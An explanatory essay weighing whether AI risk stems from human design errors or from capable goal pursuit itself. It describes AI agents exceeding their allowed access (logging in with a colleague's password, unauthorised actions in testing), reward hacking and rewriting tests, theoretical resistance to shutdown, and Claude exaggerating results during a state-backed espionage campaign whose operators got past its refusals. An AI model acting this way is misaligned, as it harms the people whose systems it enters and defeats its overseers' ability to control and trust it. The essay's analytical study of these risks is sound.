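# Is AI risk a design error by programmers or a property of the systems themselves?

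## The question and the terms it uses

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence systems will do serious harm. Sometimes people cause this harm deliberately, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to help with a fraud. Much of the research on AI safety concerns harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about where such harm comes from. Some attribute it to mistakes by the people who build and run the systems, while others think it arises in any system capable enough to pursue a goal well, however careful those people are.

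An AI agent is a model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or access to files, and chooses its own series of actions. Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a sales report by Friday, but the figures for one region are in a database it cannot open. The agent searches the company's shared files, finds an employee's password in an old message, logs in as that employee and finishes the report on time. Nobody had thought to tell it not to use other people's passwords.

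One explanation is that people made mistakes. Someone left a password in a shared folder, someone else gave the agent full access to that folder, and whoever wrote the instructions set no limits. If any one of these mistakes had been corrected, the report would have been late but no harm would have been done. A rival explanation is that the problem came from the agent's search for a way to finish the report. Using the password was one way that worked. Without it, the same search would have moved on to the next gap, and no list of prohibitions will name every gap in advance.

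The list of slips belongs to the *design-error view*, which holds that AI hazards are mistakes by the people who build, configure, test or use a system, and that society should handle them like other engineering failures or misuse. The view is practical because mistakes can be located, and engineers have long experience of finding and fixing them. In TechRadar's *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, the chief marketing officer of the security company Mimecast gives a strong version of this view, arguing that the same agent poses different risks when given to two different people because only the human has changed.

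The *system-property view* holds that the hazards arise from capable goal pursuit itself, so careful people using current methods would still face them. It rests on how optimisation works, which means searching possible actions or model settings for those that score highest on some measure. Unless the measure penalises methods the designers would dislike, those methods can score as well as acceptable ones, and the search does not exclude them. Some who hold this view also argue that very different goals give a capable agent reason to stay in operation and gain resources, a claim called instrumental convergence.

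The two views differ over whether competent, unhurried people using current methods would have encountered the same behaviour. Both are consistent with people having built the system and been surprised by it, and neither depends on the machine being conscious or spiteful.

### How a model is made, and where a mistake can sit

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules that the program follows, and when it goes wrong they can usually find the line responsible. Programmers don't write the rules of a modern AI model line by line. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 100 experts, describes how developers make one. They collect and filter huge amounts of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they run a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, over billions or trillions of examples.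 When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called *weights*, to improve the result. A large model has billions of weights, and no one sets them by hand. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. They turn the model into an agent by adding scaffolding, software that connects it to tools and memory and lets it work through a task in steps.

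People write an AI system's training procedure, choose its data, define its reward and draft its instructions. Its behaviour, however, comes from the weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot fully predict or control it. The programmer's mistake might therefore be a pattern scattered across the training data, a reward that reinforced slightly the wrong behaviour, or an instruction that a human reader would have taken differently, and there is often no way to trace a particular action to one of these. Different organisations may also be responsible for different parts of the work. A company can run its customer service chatbot on another company's model without the people who wrote the instructions and the people who trained the model ever seeing each other's work.

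None of this absolves the developer. A developer who cannot predict what a product will do and releases it anyway has made a choice, perhaps a bad one. But that choice was about whether to release the product, so inspecting the code will not reveal it.

### Five names for what went wrong

A *bug* is a fault in code that makes a program behave differently from the one its author meant to write, as when a script meant to delete duplicate records deletes every record. A *misspecified objective* is a goal or reward that developers implemented as written but does not capture what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The feedback worked as designed, but it rewarded answers for convincing the evaluators.

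In *goal misgeneralisation*, the model learns a different goal from the one rewarded, because both earned the same reward in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent scored on whether its program passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests. A *misconfiguration* is a wrong setting in the environment around a model. An executive of the security firm Mitiga describes one in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, the AI company Anthropic ran security tests on machines with a live internet connection,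 although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

These terms overlap. Reward hacking is something the agent does, and a bug in the scorer or a misspecified objective often makes it possible. *Misalignment* is the broadest term and covers any case in which a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend.

The design-error view fits some of these terms better than others. Bugs and misconfigurations are mistakes in the everyday sense. The person responsible would recognise them as mistakes, and a checklist might have caught them. A misspecified objective is harder to call a mistake if nobody knows how to write the objective out in full. In the coin example, the reward was right, but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. A defender of the design-error view can answer that the researchers should have moved the coin around during training.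 That is true, but it is easy to say once someone has noticed the problem. Early evidence that Bengio and colleagues review suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviours that the feedback process rewards by mistake. If that holds up, it favours the system-property view, because developers would see more of these failures as models improved, even if they were no more careless than before.

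### Cause, prevention and responsibility

"Whose fault was it?" can mean at least three things: what caused the behaviour, where someone could best have prevented it, and who should answer for it. The answers can differ. In the sales-report example, a person might say that an unrestricted search for any route to the goal caused the behaviour, that keeping passwords out of shared folders was the easiest way to prevent it, and that the company should answer to the colleague whose account its agent used.

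The dispute over the word "rogue" shows how easily the questions are confused. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that the label lets companies such as OpenAI avoid responsibility, on the grounds that AI cannot think for itself or take independent actions. His criticism of the companies may well be fair, but it does not depend on his claim about AI. Dog owners are responsible for bites they neither planned nor wanted, even though the dog did the biting.

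Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security firm Tenable, also thinks the word "rogue" deflects blame from poor engineering. Yet his account of the cause, in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), is close to the view that the risk is a property of the systems. He says an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing "precisely what it was optimized to do", by a path or shortcut that the developers failed to anticipate. He wants developers and deployers to face strict liability, which in law generally means liability without proof of carelessness. These positions are compatible, because someone can hold a company fully responsible for what its agent did and still think the behaviour came from optimisation and would have appeared at a better-run company too. If anything, strict liability suits that belief, because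 the victim doesn't have to identify a mistake.

Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, takes a similar view of responsibility. He has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, and in ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* he says that developers have a moral and legal duty to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, whether in testing or in service. That duty applies whatever the cause. Conversely, one can trace a harm to a plain human error and still excuse the person, if any competent engineer might have made the same error.

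Guidance from three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, distinguishes what causes an incident from who should prevent it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a voluntary document for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout because President Trump ordered the US government to use those terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Because limits can be implicit, an agent that uses someone else's password can breach one that nobody wrote down. The examples include exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error", so an event can still be a control incident when a human mistake contributed to it. The agencies treat the AI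 system as the source of the incident but make the operator responsible for prevention. Operators should build security controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit such mistakes.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

AI risks can also be divided by the human conduct behind the harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) observed that most discussion sorted them into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI by people, most clearly with malicious intent, and comparisons between AI and weapons usually refer to this kind of risk. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. The paper objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. Each also implies that changing one person's behaviour would have reduced the risk, either by giving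 a villain less access or by making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious.

They proposed adding *structural risk*, which arises from incentives and competition and does not depend on one person's mistake or malice, so changing one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. A technology can cause structural harm even when it works as intended. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the history, the railways' interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

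Their main AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system, which would have made the crash a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The engineers made a terrible decision, but anyone who replaced them would have faced the same pressures.

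On both the structural account and the system-property view, replacing an engineer with a better one will often change little. The structural account attributes this to pressure that keeps people from being careful, whereas on the system-property view the hazard would remain even if they were careful. Uber's braking system had no goal of its own, and better industry rules might have kept it switched on. Such rules would help less with an agent whose behaviour nobody yet knows how to specify, except by slowing its release.

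In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected that these two categories leave out recklessness under competition, which is what he expects to cause a catastrophe. X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Krueger thinks the large majority of it is structural, as with climate change. He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who developed and deployed the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are merely willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

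In comments on the post, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume he means the deliberate case even after he has told them many times that he does not. Others denied that "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as though no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives push them towards less caution. Rob Bensinger saw a problem with "recklessness" as a substitute. He expected researchers who do not feel reckless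 to conclude that the warning is about someone else, and the argument to drift from the AI's properties to the developers' psychology.

Part of this dispute is about the connotations of a word, and Byrnes came close to saying so. The two sides ended closer on the substance than they began. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover all existential risk, but he kept his distinction between what the designers intended and what they never wanted. That position seems right. The developers' intentions are worth recording because they bear on the cause and the remedy, but they do not settle how much blame the developers deserve. The older classification has still lasted. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they put loss of control under malfunctions. They describe competition as a pressure on deployers to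 spend less on safeguards.

### Questions to put to a case

Three questions help to judge between the design-error and system-property views when something has gone wrong.

- Which human mistake did investigators, or the company itself, name?
- What would have remained if someone had corrected that mistake beforehand?
- Does the same behaviour turn up at other developers?

The mistake behind an incident is usually easy to identify, and it can differ considerably between incidents that newspapers treat as one story. Three intrusions by AI agents prompted British government guidance in August 2026. A Mimecast executive says in TechRadar that the agents did something new in one of them and got in through security gaps that people had left open in the other two.

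The views differ most on what risk would have remained if the unintended path had been closed, which is also the hardest question to answer because nobody ran that test. Closing the path would have prevented those two intrusions, but the agent would still have tended to use any others it found. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security firm Forescout similarly concludes from the incidents that once an unintended path exists, a sufficiently capable and persistent agent may find it. How much this matters depends on how many such paths there are and whether an operator can realistically close them all.

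Repeated incidents across companies offer some evidence on whether AI risk comes from programmers' errors or from the systems themselves. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, and he puts the true number at more than 80. These counts depend on what the companies chose to publish and on his own tally. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because four companies that train their models in similar ways, under similar pressure, may be making the same mistakes. Recurrence best supports the system-property view when the companies make different mistakes but their agents behave the same way.

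## The argument that pursuing goals is itself the hazard

The main argument that AI risk is a property of the systems themselves predates all of these incidents. It concerns what a capable agent has reason to do, whatever its goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* by arguing that a chess-playing robot, which most people would think harmless, would be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". Without special precautions, he argued, the robot would resist being shut down even if nobody had given it a wish to survive, because it can't win chess games while it is off. He called self-protection and the pursuit of resources "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

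In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People feel no urge to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want. Filling in a tax return is an *instrumental* goal, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, unlike a *final* goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is named after instrumental goals.

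### The premises

As a list of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent can be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, the same few means are useful, among them staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and gaining resources.
3. The more capable an agent is, the better it recognises which means are useful, and the more likely it is to use them.
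4. Before releasing an agent, its developers cannot be confident that they have given it goals that would keep it from using those means at people's expense.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent may well seek power and resources at people's expense, although nobody told it to.

Bostrom supplied the first three premises. The fourth matters just as much, because a default tendency is alarming only if it is hard to be sure that training has removed it, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

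Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as separate axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom argues that it could even recognize that counting sand is pointless and still want to do it. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the ability to grasp them. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely developers are to produce them. If it is true, developers cannot assume that good goals will arrive automatically with intelligence.

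Bostrom's clearest example for the second premise is survival. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving until then. The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to keep its goal unchanged, since a future version with a different goal would work toward something else. Bostrom thinks this second motive may be more fundamental than survival for software agents, which can copy themselves and so need not care about any particular copy. But he allows that an agent might sometimes change its own goals, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

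The argument depends on the words "some way in the future." Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game she is playing should not spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. Omohundro's robot is therefore dangerous only if it cares about more than the current game, or if the current game is long enough for scheming to help it win. Similarly, the agent with the sales report had until Friday, which was long enough for a colleague's password to be useful.

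People who hold the design-error view have the most reason to attack the fourth premise. Bostrom lists several ways to predict what an advanced agent will do, and the first is to assume that its designers are competent. If they can reliably give it the goal they chose, it will pursue that goal, and anyone who knows their plans can forecast its behaviour. Instrumental convergence is a way to forecast its behaviour without knowing those plans.

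Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, uses the argument to distinguish AI from older technologies. Aeroplanes and bombs do harm through accidents or misuse, and the accidents are usually limited in time and place. A misaligned agent might keep working against the people trying to contain it.

### A theorem about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) attempts to prove a version of the second premise. It examines whether worries about power-seeking machines come from projecting human instincts onto software, or whether the structure of the problem would produce power-seeking without any instincts.

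They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each move from one state to another. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Only the next step matters when γ is near 0, while the distant future gets almost full weight when it is near 1.

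Power, in their definition, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* by asking how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward from *s* onwards under an optimal policy, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can instead move to the better of two states and stay there, the starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

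Suppose, for example, that an agent must end up permanently in one of ten outcomes, and that only its average reward over the very long run counts, so the route does not matter. Shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among the other nine. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the most rewarded, shutdown is optimal in 1 case out of 10 and staying on in the other 9. The power of staying on is 9/10, the average of the highest of nine draws, compared with 1/2 for shutdown.

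The 9 to 1 ratio does not depend on the rewards being random. Every reward function that ranks shutdown first has nine variants that favour staying on, each made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other nine outcomes. Turner and colleagues use swaps of this kind to prove that, in more complicated environments, if one set of lasting outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

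Their example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the maze and the ghosts but vary the scoring. In one position, going left means immediate death and a "game over" screen that never changes, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. For most ways of scoring the endings, an optimal player does not go left, even though most of these scoring rules look nothing like Pac-Man's.

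The theorem has demanding assumptions. The environment must be finite, and the agent must observe all of it and act optimally. The options must match up under relabelling, which they may not do in irregular, random environments. The result about shutdown also requires an agent whose objective is long-run average reward or close to it. Even then, more power is not always better. In one of the paper's examples, the route with more options was optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it was a detour for the rest.

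Turner and colleagues say that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. One reason the theorem falls short of this is that trained models are rarely optimal at anything. A bigger reason is that "most" in the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers choose rewards and can choose ones that favour shutdown on request. A trained model also does not necessarily pursue the reward it received in training, as the agent that went to the coin's old position showed. Researchers therefore cannot use a theorem about what would maximise a given reward to learn which behaviour training produced. They have to test models, and some have tested how models respond to shutdown.

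The theorem does establish that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without anything like fear, which was one of the points in dispute.

### Would competent engineers build it?

Turner and colleagues cite several sources in which critics attribute these worries to anthropomorphism. These include *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and a 2020 conversation between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

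LeCun and Pinker argue that humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Software did not evolve this way, so they argue that it would have these drives only if someone built them in, which nobody has a good reason to do. They also expect competent engineers to build in limits. In a 2019 online debate with Russell, LeCun argued that the danger requires people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet foolish enough to give it a stupid objective and no safeguards. Pinker has made much the same complaint. He adds that intelligence includes balancing conflicting aims, so a machine that pursued one aim at the expense of all the others would be a bad machine, and that engineers test machines before handing over control.

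Grace gives an economic version of this objection that does not depend on anyone's good sense. A system that maximised one measure would take every opportunity to increase it, including ones its users would hate, and users would notice minor cases of this long before any disaster. They would therefore prefer systems that pursue goals only in familiar ways. Employers already tend to choose staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company by unforeseen means. She concedes that the market would still favour more goal-seeking than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on people other than the users.

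Russell replies to LeCun and Pinker that nobody has to build in a survival instinct. Tarsney quotes Russell's line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot has no such instinct, is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and can disable its own off switch without losing any reward. If there is any chance that someone will press the switch before the coffee arrives, the plan most likely to deliver the coffee includes disabling the switch.

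LeCun is surely right that an engineer who saw this would add a penalty for touching the switch. But the robot, like the agent with the sales report, would then have reason to try another route, such as locking the door so nobody could reach the switch. The disagreement is over whether people can list the routes that matter before the machine finds one they missed. Neither the argument about evolution nor the coffee robot example settles this. Grace's point about the market applies only to faults that appear early and annoy the customer.

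Russell goes further in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that AI researchers made a design mistake by generally building machines to optimise a fixed objective that people supply. He thinks this is a mistake because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to let anyone correct it. He proposes building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do.

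A calculation shows why uncertainty would help. Suppose a robot believes a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth -10. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. If the robot first lets her switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the bad cases count as zero and the average rises to 7. So the robot serves her better by leaving the switch alone. Russell and three colleagues formally analyzed this kind of case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The advantage disappears if the robot is certain the plan is good, and it shrinks if the owner is a poor judge of plans.

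Russell's claim belongs partly to both views. Like the design-error view, it blames a human mistake, which he thinks people can correct by designing machines differently. But on his account, even a careful engineer who followed the field's normal methods would give the machine a fixed objective, and the machine would then have reason to resist correction because it was good at pursuing that objective. This is nearly the same as the system-property view. Which description fits better depends on what "current methods" are and whether a workable alternative exists. Calling fixed objectives an error gives engineers little to act on until there is an alternative, but once there is one, continuing to use them looks more and more like an ordinary error.

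### From a slightly wrong goal to disaster

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that much follows from this. He separates three claims that people often conflate. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity.

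Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people pursue money, but few do so in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. To show that AI agents would disempower humanity, one would therefore have to show both that power would be useful to them and that they would care so little about everything else that they would accept the harm.

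The usual way to fill this gap is to argue that developers will get the goals wrong. Thorstad replies that the size of the error matters. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, strictly speaking, but would be no cause for concern. The argument works only if an agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or has other goals that can become strong enough to outweigh it. He doubts that the known training failures point to anything so extreme.

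Thorstad's main target is an example from Russell, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad thinks this could happen if developers had to hard-code the goal as a bare instruction. But language models absorb much moral understanding from their training data. He gave the same goal to GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

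This exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could recognise the right answer to an obvious moral question, and orthogonality is not a claim about what a system can recognise. The agents behind the unauthorised actions that AI companies disclosed in 2026 could presumably have explained why people should not break into other people's computers. The exchange does not show how strongly such knowledge restrains a model halfway through a long task, when the only shortcut left is a forbidden one. Still, Thorstad has a point against the older examples, which assume a machine that takes instructions completely literally. Current models generally do not.

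Grace addresses the same step by asking how large an error in an AI's values would have to be to cause a catastrophe. People's values differ, and most would not regard a future shaped by someone else's slightly different values as a catastrophe. If an AI's values fell within the normal human range, or a little outside it, the result might be acceptable. She compares learning values with learning faces. Someone drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a model trained on many photographs almost never does. She sees a danger that the comparison could fail if a system understood its situation and pretended to have the values its trainers want. Its real values could then be almost anything, and more training data would not help.

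Thorstad also attacks the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem, and his neatest objection concerns the way outcomes are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states in which the agent could settle, the ten-outcome example now has 109 outcomes. If each is equally likely to be the most rewarded, entering Dreamland is optimal in 100 cases out of 109. A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then designers have an easy fix, which is to add a Dreamland. If she replies instead that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting outcomes was never a good guide to behaviour.

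He also objects to the swaps. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the two numbers swapped, he would be a villain, but this does not show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do creates many more villainous rearrangements of his values without making him more dangerous. How dangerous he is depends on the process that gave him his values, which the theorem leaves out.

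Both are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast, but they weaken the reasoning behind it less. The coffee robot disables its switch because it cannot deliver coffee while it is off, and dividing the "off" state into a hundred separate states does not change that.

Tarsney's paper contains the best available reply, although it appeared before Thorstad's 2026 paper and responds to a version from 2024. He sets aside reinforcement learning and considers any agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it scores every outcome and picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. One position gives the agent more power than another if it can bring about everything the other allows and more besides. Survival usually gives it more power than destruction, because a destroyed agent can have no further effect on the world, while a surviving agent could get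 roughly the same result by doing nothing. Survival therefore leaves the agent at least as well off by its own scoring, and possibly better off, so it may accept some sacrifice or risk to survive. This argument compares sets of options directly, so it does not depend on how many separate outcomes "off" is divided into.

Tarsney acknowledges that this predicts little. Most real choices make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder, and then which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants. For example, an agent facing the same ten outcomes might be able either to rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or to raise the chance of one to 1/4 and leave the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the others will rule that one out. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the second option, which gives that outcome a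 1/4 chance instead of 1/9.

The exception is absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with such power could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, so most agents would be tempted to seek it, whatever their goals, unless their prospects were already very good or they would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney's reply bears on the bank robbery because a robber gains only some money, while a superhuman system might have a real chance of gaining nearly everything. If future agents instead have many rivals, and trying to seize power is risky and usually fails, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of rather little help in predicting what they will do.

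Thorstad could still answer that a decent agent would turn down even absolute power, and Tarsney does not claim otherwise. Tarsney treats agents' goals as random to model our ignorance of them, and he leaves open whether training will reliably produce agents averse to seizing power. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Together, the two papers leave the argument dependent on its fourth premise. Most people have scruples that keep them from robbing banks, and an AI model has to get such scruples from its training.

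Much of this dispute concerns whether humans will lose control entirely, but choosing between the design-error and system-property views doesn't require settling that question. An agent that borrows a colleague's password to finish a report on time is engaged in ordinary goal pursuit, the subject of the middle of Thorstad's three claims. He concedes that some badly specified rewards and wrongly learned goals will arise and escape detection. Someone could accept everything he says about catastrophe and still expect careful developers to encounter agents that do this.

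## Comparing AI with a misused weapon or tool

The argument from instrumental convergence is about harm that nobody wanted. Often somebody does want the harm, and AI is then naturally compared with a weapon. A gun has no plans of its own, so we explain a shooting by the actions of the person who aimed the gun, and we hold that person responsible. If AI is like a gun in this respect, most of its risk comes from its users, and the design-error view, which covers misuse as well as mistakes, is largely right.

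### A spying campaign with people in charge

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

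People chose the targets, built the software that gave Claude its tasks, and got around Claude's training to refuse such work. Claude then did most of the hands-on work, surveying networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data by its value to a spy. At certain points, such as before moving from surveying a network to attacking it, Claude stopped for a person to decide whether to continue. Anthropic estimates in its public summary that people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

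Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but that share of the labour is weak evidence of who was in control. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours. The human operator worked for two to ten minutes, reviewing the plan and approving the attack, much as a general signs an order but does very little of the fighting.

Outsiders had trouble checking the account. Security companies that report an intrusion usually publish traces of the attackers, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other defenders can search for them. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a hostile article on the website Stork.ai, criticized Anthropic for publishing none. The complaint is accurate, though the website carries little authority. Anthropic also had to correct its summary a day after publishing it, because it had wrongly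 given the request rate as thousands per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

Claude also exaggerated, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The 80–90% figure is best taken as approximate, because it is a company's estimate of what its own product did, based on records that outsiders have not seen. None of this is a reason to doubt that the campaign happened.

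The exact share matters less here than the fact that those 30 organisations would not have been attacked without the operators. Such misuse is not rare. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to more than 30 other groups with similar labels.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that developers mostly can't stop people from causing harm with AI by building models that refuse to help them. They think it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how someone will use it.

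Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose a user asks a model for an email saying that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attachment. The email is routine if the attachment is a timetable, but part of an attack if the attachment contains malicious software. The model has no access to the attachment, so it can't distinguish the two cases and could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

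Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask a model concerns general biology, so a model that was sure never to help one would also have to refuse ordinary biologists. A propagandist could use even a model that never produced a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

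They conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past activity, from which an analyst can learn far more than from any single request. In the GTG-1002 case, for example, Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, then banned the accounts and notified the victims. By then, the group had already broken into several organisations.

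Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their claim for output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, which they want models to refuse to produce. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. They also say that their essay is mainly about misuse, and that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking.

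The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thought the essay made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought. He found blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

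Their argument has a larger gap when applied to agents, though. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineers assess a system where it will be used, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Researchers on the most advanced AI usually look at what a model might do in any setting, including whether it could evade human control. The phishing argument depends on a user withholding information from the model. The agent with the sales report had all the context it needed, because it had read the message containing the password and could see whose password it was. If it logged in anyway, missing information can't explain the fault, and changing the model's behaviour is an obvious place to start.

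### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, extended the argument to misalignment. They think the main defences against misalignment also lie outside the model, in secure software and well-protected infrastructure, and that the same defences work against human attackers.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit the Earth or not, and better measurements settled the question. More observation can't settle whether a nuclear war will happen.

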